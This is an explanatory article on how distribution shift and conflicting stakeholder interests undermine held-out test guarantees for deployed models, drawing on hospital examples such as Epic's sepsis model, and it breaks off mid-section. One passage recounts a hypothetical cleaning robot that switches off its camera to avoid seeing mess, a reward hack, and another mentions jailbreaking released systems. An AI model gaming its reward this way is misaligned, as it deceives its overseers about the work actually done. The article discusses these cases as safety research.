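# Machine-learning models in changing conditions with many stakeholders: what fixed tests miss and how to close the gap

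## The two settings and what a held-out test assumes

Machine learning means fitting a prediction rule, or model, to examples instead of writing the rule by hand. For example, a bank fits a model to past loans, or a hospital fits one to past patients, and then applies it to new cases. Before release, developers normally run a held-out test, in which they set aside part of the data, fit the model to the rest, and count its mistakes on the part they set aside. This test suits a setting where the data are stationary and one party decides what counts as a good prediction. Stationary means that the data's probability distribution (how often each kind of case turns up, and with what outcome) stays the same from training through use.

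Many models are used in a different setting, where the data are non-stationary, meaning that their distribution changes over time, sometimes because of the model itself. The model also has many stakeholders, the people and organisations that act on its outputs or are affected by them, whether or not they had a say in its design. One of these stakeholders is the deployer, the organisation that puts the model into use and decides how to act on its outputs. How useful a passed test is under these conditions depends on what the test guarantees.

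### Training, loss and the held-out test

In the university textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty*, Seldin (2025) uses the example of a teacher who wants to predict from a student's average homework grade whether that student will pass the final exam. Each possible threshold grade gives one candidate rule, which predicts "pass" above the threshold and "fail" below it. Training means trying the candidates on last year's students, whose results the teacher already has, and keeping the one that does best.

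The loss function defines "best" by assigning a number to each kind of mistake. The simplest loss is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, which makes the average loss the error rate. The error rate is often a poor measure of what people care about. In Seldin's example of a fire alarm, the house is worth 3,000,000 Danish kroner and calling out the fire brigade costs 2,000. The cheapest policy on average is to sound the alarm whenever the chance of fire exceeds about 1 in 1,500. For a house worth 10,000,000 kroner, the threshold drops to about 1 in 5,000. The best alarm differs between the two houses even with the same sensor and data, because the loss depends on who is using it.

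After training, a model's error on the training data is a bad guide to its error on new data. Seldin compares this to choosing an archer for a competition after one trial shot each. If there are enough poor archers, one of them will probably hit the bullseye by luck and be chosen. Training picks the luckiest candidate rule in the same way. In the extreme case, a rule that copies the outcome of the most similar past example makes no mistakes on its training data, because each case's most similar example is itself. Held-out data remove this bias because they had no part in the choice. Hardt (2025), in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, calls the split into training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on.

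### What 10,000 test cases guarantee

The measured error on a test set is still an estimate, and how far off it can be has an exact answer. Write $L$ for the true error, the average loss over every case the source could produce, and $\hat L$ for the error measured on $m$ held-out cases. If each loss lies between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality (a result in probability theory from 1963) gives

$$P(|\hat L - L| \ge \varepsilon) \le 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}.$$

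The left side is the probability of drawing an unlucky test set, one whose measured error misses the true error by $\varepsilon$ or more. Set the right side equal to a tolerated risk $\delta$, solve for $\varepsilon$, and the margin of error is

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}},$$

which is the term that *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) adds to the measured error in its "hold-out bound". With 10,000 cases and a 5% risk, $\varepsilon$ comes to 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. A model that errs on 5% of the test cases therefore has a true error between roughly 3.6% and 6.4%, with 95% confidence. A thousand cases would give a margin of 4.3 points, and halving the margin always takes four times as many cases.

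The formula does not depend on the kind of model being tested, so it applies equally to a threshold on one grade and to a neural network with billions of adjustable numbers. This is a large part of why the field relies on it so heavily, but it holds only under certain conditions.

One assumption is that the developers fixed the model before looking at the test cases. Research groups test thousands of models on the same public test sets and build on whatever scores well. If someone tests 1,000 models chosen in advance and wants the guarantee to hold for all of them at once, the margin for 10,000 cases grows from 1.4 to about 2.3 points. If each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones, the worst-case margin is considerably larger. The effect seems to be smaller in practice. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reviews studies that built new test sets for heavily used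 benchmarks, and in one of them the models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. Another group made a new test set for MNIST, a widely used collection of handwritten digits, and found no sign that models had adapted to the old one.

The cases must also be independent. Suppose a hospital's test set holds 10,000 readings, 25 from each of 400 patients. If the readings from one patient rise and fall together, the set may carry little more information than 400 independent cases, which give a margin of 6.8 points.

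$L$ is the error only on the distribution that produced the test cases. For example, an invented hospital alert model estimates on a patient's first day whether the patient will deteriorate within the next two days, and pages a nurse if the estimated chance is high enough. It errs on 5% of 10,000 held-out stays. Then a neighbouring hospital closes its stroke unit, and stroke patients come to make up a fifth of the ward. The model errs on 30% of them and still on 5% of the others, so its error on the ward is now $0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 30\% = 10\%$. The interval from 3.6% to 6.4% is still correct for the ward as it was before the change.

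A second term in the bound makes this visible. With the same 95% confidence,

$$|L_{\text{use}} - \hat L_{\text{test}}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} + d(D_{\text{test}}, D_{\text{use}}),$$

where $D_{\text{test}}$ and $D_{\text{use}}$ are the distributions of cases in the test and in use, and $d$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event. More test cases shrink the square root and leave $d$ where it was. In the stroke example $d$ can be as large as 0.2, which swamps the 0.0136. And nobody can work out $d$ from the test data alone, because half of what it compares lies in the future.

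### Three assumptions in standard practice

Distribution shift is any difference between the distribution a model was trained or tested on and the one it encounters in use. Researchers have studied it for decades, but *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) argues that the dominant methods in machine learning still make three assumptions that are rarely stated.

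- Exogeneity: the process that generates the data is independent of the model. The world does not react.
- Stationarity: the distribution in use matches the one in training and evaluation.
- Singleton framing: there is one optimiser acting on the world, and everybody else is part of the scenery, to predict or exploit.

These three assumptions are linked. If the world reacts to the model, exogeneity fails, and stationarity normally fails too because the data change. Stationarity can also fail while exogeneity holds. An influenza wave, for example, changes the patients on a ward whether or not the ward has an alert model. This is an outside shift, one that would have happened without the model. In a model-caused shift, responses to the deployed model change the data. Seldin's exam example contains a model-caused shift that he doesn't discuss. He suggests that a school could use the predictions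 to decide who may sit the exam. The school would then never find out whether the students it turned away would have passed, and next year's training data would contain only students whom this year's rule had approved.

Trivedi and colleagues see these assumptions at every stage of building a modern language model. Developers train it on a fixed collection of text, tune it against a frozen reward model (a model trained on human choices between outputs to score how desirable an output is), and compare its scores on fixed test suites. In their notation, an evaluation is a pair $(\mathcal{D}, \mu)$, where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of test situations and $\mu$ is the scoring rule. The evaluation is static if $\mathcal{D}$ is the same for every policy $\pi$ being tested. Adding more tasks, or more varied ones, broadens $\mathcal{D}$ but doesn't change this. In use, the distribution depends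 on the policy, written $\mathcal{D}_\pi$, because people and other systems respond to what $\pi$ does.

The paper is a position paper with no experiments of its own, so it is better evidence of the assumptions behind standard practice than of how much harm they cause. Its further claim, that the harder a system exploits past patterns, the faster other parties abandon them, needs evidence from other sources. The three assumptions are a problem in hospitals, markets and schools, but they are reasonable for some other jobs. Classifying a galaxy, for example, does not change its shape, and Trivedi and colleagues expect methods built on the assumptions to keep working in narrow domains.

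### Four situations for one hospital model

The alert model's data may stay the same or change, and one stakeholder or several may matter. These two conditions are independent, so any of the four combinations is possible.

| | One stakeholder | Many stakeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary data | The model runs in the background, the mix of patients is steady, and one consultant reads the scores afterwards. The measured error carries over. | The mix of patients is just as steady, but nurses, managers and patients weigh false alarms against missed cases differently. The error rates carry over; the right threshold is in dispute. |
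| Non-stationary data | New kinds of patient arrive, or staff treat flagged patients early and so change the records. One consultant still sets the goal. The measured error goes out of date. | Nurses mute alerts, doctors change what they write in the chart, and intensive care changes its admission rule. These groups also want different things from a better model. |

The held-out guarantee applies in full in the top left cell, which covers fewer cases than it seems to. The model there has to run in the background, because once staff act on its alerts, they change the outcomes it predicts. If a nurse reaches a flagged patient in time and prevents a collapse, the record shows an alert with no deterioration after it, just as it would for a false alarm.

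In the top right cell, the guarantee still holds, but it resolves less than one would hope. Suppose a ward manager considers one missed case as bad as 20 false alarms. The manager's best policy is to page a nurse whenever the chance of deterioration is above 1 in 21, or 4.8%. A patient who considers a miss as bad as 200 false alarms would want the nurse paged whenever the chance is above 1 in 201, or 0.5%. The two can agree on every number in the test results and still disagree about when to page, and even ten times as much test data would not resolve that disagreement.

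A hospital with hundreds of staff may count as one stakeholder or many. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) treats an institution as a single stakeholder if it is internally aligned and organised enough for an AI system to treat it as one person, but leaves open how to tell whether it is. For the alert model, a workable criterion might be that everyone whose view counts would choose about the same threshold. By that standard, many hospitals contain several stakeholders. Patients are usually the affected party, the stakeholder who bears the consequences without controlling the model, and they rarely take part in choosing the threshold.

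### Two meanings of "many stakeholders"

"Many stakeholders" can mean many parties who act and adapt, or many parties whose interests conflict. The right-hand column of the table combines these two meanings, as the literature tends to do.

People can adapt to a model even when their goals don't conflict. In a ward where everyone wants patients to survive and would choose the same threshold, the nurses might still learn to trust the pager. They would check flagged patients more often and the others a little less often, so the records of unflagged patients would contain fewer entries, and a model that uses those records would receive inputs unlike its training data. Trivedi and colleagues describe three ways this kind of change happens: people change their behaviour (their example is pilots whose flying skills decline with heavy use of the autopilot), organisations change their rules, and other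 algorithms are retrained.

Conflict can arise without adaptation. The manager and the patient, with their 4.8% and 0.5%, could disagree for years even if the data stayed stable. Trivedi and colleagues discuss this separately, under value pluralism. They argue that every objective function favours some values over others and so settles a disagreement that an open society leaves unresolved.

The two settings also fail in different ways. When parties adapt, the measured error stops being accurate, whereas when interests conflict it can stay accurate while the choice of objective remains unjustified. Retraining the deployed model on newer data may correct an out-of-date error rate, but it does nothing for a patient who objects to the threshold. Nor does a fair procedure for choosing the threshold fix thin records. Deployers who mistake one problem for the other can spend a lot of money on the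 wrong remedy.

The two problems add to each other. A doctor who thinks the threshold is wrong may record patients' data differently to get around it, so a conflict of interests causes a distribution shift. This is the case in the bottom right cell of the table, and it is why fixing the data and the objective one after the other may not work there.

### How the two concerns entered AI safety

Work on AI safety addressed changing data before it addressed many stakeholders. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) set out five research problems about accidents and illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that is the fastest route (side effects), or switch off its camera so that it sees no mess (reward hacking). It might get too little human checking because checking takes people's time (scalable oversight), or try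 a wet mop on an electrical socket (safe exploration). The fifth problem, distributional shift, was that cleaning methods the robot learned in one building might be dangerous in another.

Amodei and colleagues formalise the problem with a model that developers train on a distribution $p_0$ and deploy on a possibly different one, $p^*$. They want the model to often do well on $p^*$, and to detect when it is doing badly so that it can act cautiously or call for human help. The second requirement matters more for safety. They report that some of them had seen speech recognisers trained on clean recordings get noisy speech wrong with high confidence. A medical classifier that fails in the same way would give a wrong diagnosis so confidently that nobody sends the case to a doctor for review. Safety checks that rely on trained models can fail just as silently.

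In this account, $p^*$ does not depend on the model. The paper defines an accident as a harmful result that departs from what "a human designer" had in mind, so there is only one set of intentions to satisfy. Other people's interests come up briefly under side effects, which the paper compares to externalities, the economists' term for costs that fall on someone outside a transaction. Later work widened the idea of shift. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) matches particular causes of shift with particular safety problems, so that methods from one field can be used in the other. *Safety Cases* (2024) counts any systematic difference between the evaluation and deployment environments as a shift. One of its examples is an increase in the resources people put into jailbreaking a system (getting it to break its own rules), which is plainly a response to the system's release.

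Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation and classify it by whether there are one or more of each, listing humans first: single/single, single/multi, multi/single and multi/multi. The alert model is a multi/single case because people on the ward disagree about what it should do. It becomes multi/multi when a bed-allocation system and an insurer's claims model start to work from the same records. They observe that most technical safety research had concentrated on single/single delegation, which means getting one system to do what one person wants. Their concern was human extinction, but their argument about the number of parties also applies when the stakes are lower.

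They acknowledge that one could solve the single/single problem and leave the rest to ordinary politics. As evidence that this can work, they cite the Montreal Protocol, in which governments agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals in 1987, 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. Their counterexample is the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from trading algorithms that competing firms were running at the same time. They don't predict which precedent AI will follow, and argue only that it would be wise to prepare for the multi/multi case in technical detail before anyone needs the answers.

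Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, then compared three of the five problems described by Amodei and colleagues with real incidents. In two fatal crashes, people did not use safety mechanisms that worked. In March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its human operator was looking at a phone. Although the software had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk, the US National Transportation Safety Board named Uber's inadequate safety culture as the cause. It found that managers had the means to review what their operators were doing but "rarely did so". In the 2016 Tesla crash, the driver could have overridden the Autopilot system at any moment but had come to rely on it too much to do so.

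Raji and Dobbe's hospital case is IBM's Watson at the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, on which the centre spent $62 million over five years. Privacy law prevented the use of patient records, so Watson's recommendations drew on official guidelines and published studies. Its advice was often too general to help in the clinic. Doctors then revised the lung cancer guidelines because of a new drug, which had been approved on results from 55 patients, four of whom had lung cancer. Four patients were too few to change Watson's predictions. Raji and Dobbe present the end of the project as a result of this, but their account needs some caution because they date the drug to 2018, while the article they cite for the shutdown appeared in 2017. The case still illustrates how a treatment standard can change without a corresponding change in a model. They classify it under scalable oversight. Distributional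 shift is not among the three problems they re-examine, though Watson seems as good an example of it as any.

These few incidents were picked because each fits a definition, so they cannot show how often failures are social rather than technical. But in both car crashes, an analysis of the model alone would have missed the causes that investigators found.

### Why a passed test is a safety matter

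A bad test result is fairly safe because it usually stops a release, but a good one changes what people do. Given a 5% error rate, a hospital board may let the alert model run without a second check, move night staff elsewhere, or tell nurses to follow the pager unless they can justify ignoring it. Each step removes a safeguard that would have caught the model's mistakes, and each relies on an error rate measured on last year's patients under last year's staffing, not on the ward as it runs after these changes. If the model also fails silently and confidently, in the way Amodei and colleagues describe, nothing on the ward will show that the error rate no longer holds.

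A successful model also gets used outside the conditions of its test. Critch and Krueger's multiplicity thesis says that once a system works well for one stakeholder, others have reason to seek a share of control over it, and its creators have reason to sell copies. They had very powerful systems in mind, but the creators of a modest one have the same commercial incentive. If a second hospital buys the alert model because of the 5% measured at the first, it has no measurement on its own patients, and its nurses and patients had no part in choosing the threshold.

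## How data change for reasons outside the model

Outside shifts, changes that would happen even without the model, have many sources. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, lists changes in patient populations, disease prevalence, coding systems, scanners and workflows among those that can make a medical model less accurate over time. How much damage a change does depends mostly on which part of the data it affects.

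### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $X$ for the information a model receives about a case, such as a patient's readings, and $Y$ for the outcome it predicts. The joint distribution $P(X,Y)$ gives the probability of each combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

$$P(X,Y) = P(X)\,P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y).$$

The bar means "given", so $P(Y \mid X)$ is the chance of each outcome for a patient with particular readings. The usual names for shifts depend on which factor changes.

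| Shift | What changes | What stays the same | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | $P(X)$ | $P(Y \mid X)$ | More elderly patients arrive, but a patient with given readings is as likely to deteriorate as before. |
| Label shift | $P(Y)$ | $P(X \mid Y)$ | Deterioration becomes rarer, but the patients who deteriorate have the same kinds of readings as before. |
| Concept shift | $P(Y \mid X)$ | Sometimes $P(X)$ | A new drug halves the risk for patients with given readings. |

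Real changes usually mix these types, and the classification also depends on the model's inputs. The closure of the neighbouring hospital's stroke unit is a covariate shift for the alert model if the inputs include the diagnosis, because a stroke patient with given readings is as likely to deteriorate as before. If the inputs don't include the diagnosis, the same closure is a concept shift, because the patients with a given blood pressure are now a different mix, with a different risk.

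Label shift also changes $P(Y \mid X)$, but in a way that one number determines. If the prevalence (the share of patients who have the outcome) moves from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, Bayes' rule multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}.$$

If prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the factor is 0.18, and a patient whose risk was 30% now has a risk of about 7%. A hospital that knows the new prevalence can correct every score this way, provided the scores were accurate risks before the change. Concept shift can't be corrected this way, because the old data contain no information about the new relation.

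The timing of a change also affects how easy it is to notice. A pandemic changes the data within weeks, and people tend to notice. An ageing population changes them so gradually that no single month looks unusual. Influenza returns every winter, but a test set drawn at random from a full year averages over the seasons, so a model can match its tested error rate over the year and still do worse than that every January.

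### How far the error can rise

The total variation distance $d$, which appeared in the bound for the held-out test, limits how much any of these shifts can raise a fixed classifier's error. Let $P$ be the old joint distribution and $Q$ the new one, and let $A$ be the set of all cases that the classifier $h$ gets wrong. Its error is the probability of landing in $A$, which is $P(A)$ before the shift and $Q(A)$ after it. Since $d$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any set, the difference for this particular set cannot exceed it:

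$$\text{err}_Q(h) - \text{err}_P(h) = Q(A) - P(A) \le \sup_B |Q(B) - P(B)| = d(P,Q).$$

The proof assumes nothing about the type of model or shift, so the bound is rarely reassuring. If a model has 5% error and the distance is 0.2, its error could rise to 25%. That worst case happens only if all the probability that moves goes from cases the model gets right to cases it gets wrong. The stroke patients made up a fifth of the ward but raised the error only to 10%.

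A deployer can seldom compute $d$, because it depends on outcomes as well as inputs, and outcomes arrive late. Comparing only the old and new inputs is not enough. If every outcome flipped while the inputs stayed the same, the distance between the input distributions would be zero, but the error would rise from 5% to 95%.

### When the condition becomes rarer

The error rate also may not be the number that matters. Suppose the alert model flags 80% of the patients who will deteriorate (its sensitivity) and doesn't flag 90% of those who won't (its specificity). If 100 of 1,000 patients deteriorate (a prevalence of 10%), the model flags 80 of them and 90 of the other 900, so 80 of its 170 alerts, or 47%, are correct.

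If the prevalence then falls to 2% and the model stays the same, it catches 16 of the 20 patients who deteriorate and raises 98 false alarms among the other 980. Only 16 of the 114 alerts, or 14%, are correct. A nurse now has to answer about seven pages to find each deteriorating patient, up from about two.

Meanwhile the error rate has improved slightly, from 11% to 10.2%. The total variation distance for this shift is only 0.08, so the error rate could not have risen above 19%. The nurses have a good reason to stop answering, but neither the error rate nor the distance shows it.

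The most common score in medical studies, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), also doesn't reflect this change. It is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen patient with the condition above a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Because the definition takes one patient from each group, the relative sizes of the groups don't affect the score. The AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether, for example, 20% of the patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the condition.

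### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known measured failure is that of a model for predicting sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Epic Systems, which makes hospital record software, built the model from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

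Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's health system from December 2018 to October 2019. They measured an AUROC of 0.63. The developer's fact sheet had given 0.76 to 0.83, according to *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed* (Becker's Hospital Review). With alerts set to a score of 6 or more, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. About 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis. The model flagged 183 septic patients who had not received antibiotics in time, the group its alerts could help most, and they made up 7% of the sepsis cases.

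The comparison can't show that a few years of shift caused the gap, because Michigan's patients came from a different place as well as a different time, and the two sides defined sepsis differently. One of the Michigan researchers said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, from the University of Michigan's IHPI, that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied on billing codes, which he considered too imprecise.

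Changing only the definition of sepsis can change a model's score considerably. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran Epic's later version silently on 198,494 encounters in Massachusetts and compared the same predictions with three standard definitions of sepsis. The AUROC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on the definition. This 0.09 difference is from a different version of the model, but it is more than half of the smallest gap between Epic's figures and Michigan's.

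The first version did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, also from the University of Michigan's IHPI. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside validations with AUROCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83. According to TechTarget, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* pooled such studies and found lower and more variable results than Epic's own, with an average AUROC of 0.65 for the sepsis model. There is strong evidence that Epic's test results did not carry over to other hospitals, but only weak evidence that the model got worse as it aged, because hardly any of these studies followed one hospital over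 time.

In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which hospitals can tune on data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated it on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original at the same sites. This is a real improvement, although the new version was already triggering alerts during the study, and doctors' responses to them may have inflated its scores. As of August 2025, Epic reported that 95 organisations were using the new version and more than 100 still had the original.

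Even with the improved model, catching 60% of sepsis cases required an alert threshold of 14 at one site and 37 at another, on a scale from 0 to 100. At the thresholds that caught 60% of cases, the model gave no alert for 96% of non-septic patients in Cleveland and 88% in Portland. Yet 20% of alerts were correct in Cleveland, compared with 26% in Portland, because sepsis was more than three times as common among the Portland patients.

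COVID-19 produced a much more sudden shift. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts from Epic's original model before and after each health system's first case. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9% three weeks before the first case to 21% three weeks after it. Part of the increase came from having fewer patients. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and held 35% fewer patients, so the earlier 953 alerts a day would have raised the share to 14% even without any new alerts. But the number of alerts also rose, to 1,363 a day. The University of Michigan switched the alerts off in April 2020 after nurses complained that there were too many.

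The study did not measure whether the extra alerts were correct. The remaining patients were sicker, so the model may have ranked them about as well as before. Either way, the alerts were a problem for the nurses because hospitals had designed their response for bacterial sepsis and had few staff to spare.

### WILDS and Wild-Time

The sepsis studies show how hard it is to separate the effect of shift from other differences between two tests. Two public benchmarks tried to do this systematically. In 2021, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues released WILDS, a collection of ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice, such as new hospitals, camera locations and regions of the world. In one task, a model learned to recognise tumour tissue on slides from some hospitals and then classified slides from another. Its accuracy was 93% on parts of the training slides held back from training and 70% on slides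 from the new hospital.

The comparison with familiar data makes such a number useful. A model may score low at a new hospital only because the cases there are harder, and any model would do badly on them. WILDS therefore reported its results next to a baseline without the shift and, where possible, took that baseline from the new conditions.

Wild-Time (Yao, Choi and colleagues, 2022) applied the idea to change over time, using school yearbook photographs, satellite images, intensive-care records, news headlines and research papers. Models trained on earlier years performed about 20% worse on average on later ones, and 13 existing methods for learning or adapting did not reliably prevent the loss. Both benchmarks are now mainly of historical interest because they used models that were small by current standards and split their data at fixed points, which meas’s the difference between two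 periods rather than the month-by-month decline of a model in use.

### Models that nobody updated

Recent studies have followed individual models for longer. In *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) trained a model on emergency patients at a hospital near Perth, Australia, in 2016 and 2017. The model uses what a nurse records on arrival to estimate the chance that a patient will need a hospital bed. They then tested it quarter by quarter on 455,496 visits from 2018 to 2023.

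The model's AUROC rose from 0.860 in the training period to an average of 0.875 afterwards. But versions retrained every three or six months reached about 0.89 on the same later patients, so the task had become easier and the old model had fallen behind. Adding up patients' predicted chances of needing a bed should give the number of beds the hospital needs, but the average daily error in this total rose from almost nothing in training to 7.4 beds. With about 208 visits a day, this corresponds to a bias of around 3.6 percentage points per patient, if the errors all run in the same direction. A bias like that doesn't change how patients are ranked, so AUROC did not reveal it. The worst quarter was early 2022, during Western Australia's first large COVID-19 wave.

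This study also gives a rare chance to try the total variation bound on real data. Williams and colleagues trained a separate model to distinguish the 2016–2017 visits from the later ones, with an AUROC of 0.701. An AUROC of $a$ implies a distance of at least $1-\sqrt{2(1-a)}$, which here is 0.23. Under the bound, the admission model's error could therefore have risen from 18.6% to 41% or more. It fell to 17.0%, so the bound held but didn't help in deciding whether to keep the model.

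Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, found a similar order of events in four medical systems that one large organisation left unchanged for 18 to 24 months. In the first six months, the AUROC of a sepsis model fell only from 0.80 to 0.79. Its calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread as widely as they should be and lower when they are too extreme, fell from 0.99 to 0.86. The AUROC later fell to 0.75 and the slope to 0.69. The exception was an imaging model, whose AUROC fell further, from 0.86 to 0.79, while its calibration worsened less.

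The changes were associated more with missing and late inputs than with changes in the patients' age or sex. If laboratory results start arriving an hour later, the model has less information about the same patients. This is useful to know because a hospital can count missing inputs the same day, whereas outcomes may take weeks to arrive. However, the evidence comes from a single author at one organisation, the systems are anonymous, and the associations do not establish causes. Some of the systems also influenced treatment, so the models may have caused part of the decline.

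Metrics need the same care outside the clinic. *A machine learning framework for predicting healthcare insurance claim denials* tested a model that used a table of billing records to predict which claims an insurer would refuse. Its PR-AUC, a score based on the share of flagged claims that were actually refused and the share of refused claims that the model flagged, was 0.881 for the first month after training and 0.777 for the whole first year. Part of this drop reflects a fall in the share of refused claims from 45% to 33%, which lowers PR-AUC even for a model that ranks claims equally well. The AUROC, which does not directly depend on that share, fell by only 0.035. For medical practices that were absent from the training data, the PR-AUC was 0.677, a further drop about as large as the apparent decline over the year.

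Some models hold up well. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* trained a separate model on each year of Hong Kong hospital data from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. The AUROC for predicting death was 0.852 with the 2008 data and 0.878 with the 2017 data, so the older data ranked patients by risk almost as well. Calibration could still have gone wrong, as it did in Perth. Dutta and colleagues looked for weekly changes in the second version of Epic's model and found none, but their data ran from mid-March to the end of August and left out most of the winter.

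Vela and colleagues found degradation in 91% of 128 combinations of model and dataset. *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against reading this widely quoted figure as the share of medical tools that will fail. The 91% includes small declines as well as dangerous ones, and would probably include the Hong Kong models.

### Language models change in three ways

A language model's stored numbers do not decay, but its answers can still become worse for three separate reasons.

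The most familiar case is stale knowledge. Training text ends at some date, and the right answer to "who is the health minister?" may change the week after. This is pure concept shift, because the correct answer changes while the question stays the same. In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) trained models on text up to a cut-off date and found that they got worse at predicting text the further past the cut-off it was written. Making the models larger did not solve this. Current systems can often search the web, which helps with published facts if the system runs the search and finds a reliable page.

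Users and their tasks also change. Suppose an assistant answers 90% of short questions correctly and 60% of questions about long documents. If long documents make up a tenth of its work, its overall accuracy is 87%. If people come to trust it and long documents grow to half of its work, its overall accuracy drops to 75%, even though its accuracy on each task stays the same. A benchmark with a fixed mix of questions would still give 87%. This is a covariate shift, and training on newer text won't help unless it also makes the model better at long documents.

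The remaining cause is an update by the provider, in which case the data may not have changed at all. A company that builds a product on someone else's model may then get different results from the same prompt. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave the same questions to the March and June 2023 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would give.

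An earlier draft of that paper reported a fall from 98% to 2%, because its test contained only primes and the newer version had switched to answering "composite" nearly every time. The size of the measured drop depended heavily on the mix of labels in the test, much as the share of correct alerts depends on prevalence. Deployers need to know which version is running because such changes can happen, although these results are too old and too narrow, covering two versions of one model, to show how large or frequent the changes are now. The total variation bound does not apply when the version changes, because it holds only for a fixed classifier.

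### Whether larger models solve the problem

Most of the measured failures above involve fairly small models trained on data from a few hospitals. One might argue that pretraining on enormous collections of text and images already solves the problem of distribution shift, because the training data then include almost every kind of input.

This is largely true for some covariate shifts. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images from the internet, with a standard network trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Both classified 76% of ImageNet's test photographs correctly. On sketches of the same objects, the standard network got 25% right and CLIP 60%. But CLIP classified only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a very simple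 model trained on the pixels. Radford and colleagues found almost nothing resembling those digits in CLIP's training data. Pretraining seems to help mainly because the training data cover more conditions, so the benefit depends on whether the new conditions resemble something in that data.

Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, distinguish constant relations between inputs and outcomes from changing ones. A model that has learned a constant relation, such as one produced by a physical mechanism, can be useful beyond its training data. If the relation changes, the model is reliable only under the conditions of its training. More data from before the change does not help, because it only makes the estimate of the old relation more precise.

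A larger model does not fix label shift either. In the prevalence example, even with a far better model, with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, the share of correct alerts would fall from 68% to 28%. That model would be more useful than the old one at both prevalence levels, but the hospital would still need the local prevalence to set a sensible threshold. A larger model also cannot recover a blood test that has not reached the record, though it may predict better without it. Epic's second version combined a different type of model with tuning on each hospital's own patients. All four sites did the tuning, so comparing the two versions cannot show how much of the gain came from local data.

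Large language models have one advantage over older models: users can describe a change in the prompt. A doctor can paste in a new treatment guideline or state how common a disease currently is. This turns a concept shift into a change in the input, which the model may handle well. It works only once someone has noticed the change and described it correctly, and in the first weeks of a new disease there may be no guideline to paste.

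## How a deployed model changes the data it meets

A deployed model can cause the data shift that makes it inaccurate. For example, a bank's model rates a loan applicant as risky, so the bank charges her a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make her more likely to default. If she defaults, the bank later retrains the model on data that include a default the old model helped to cause. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to introduce a general theory of model-caused shifts in settings with one deployer.

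A deployed model can change the data it meets even when nobody is trying to manipulate the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a navigation app that recommends the fastest road after a concert. So many drivers take the road that it becomes congested, and the prediction turns out wrong.

### The map from model to data

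Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Perdomo and colleagues describe the world's response with a distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the distribution of cases that the deployer meets after putting model $\theta$ into use. If the model has no influence, $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ is the same for every $\theta$. The loss that matters in use is the performative risk,

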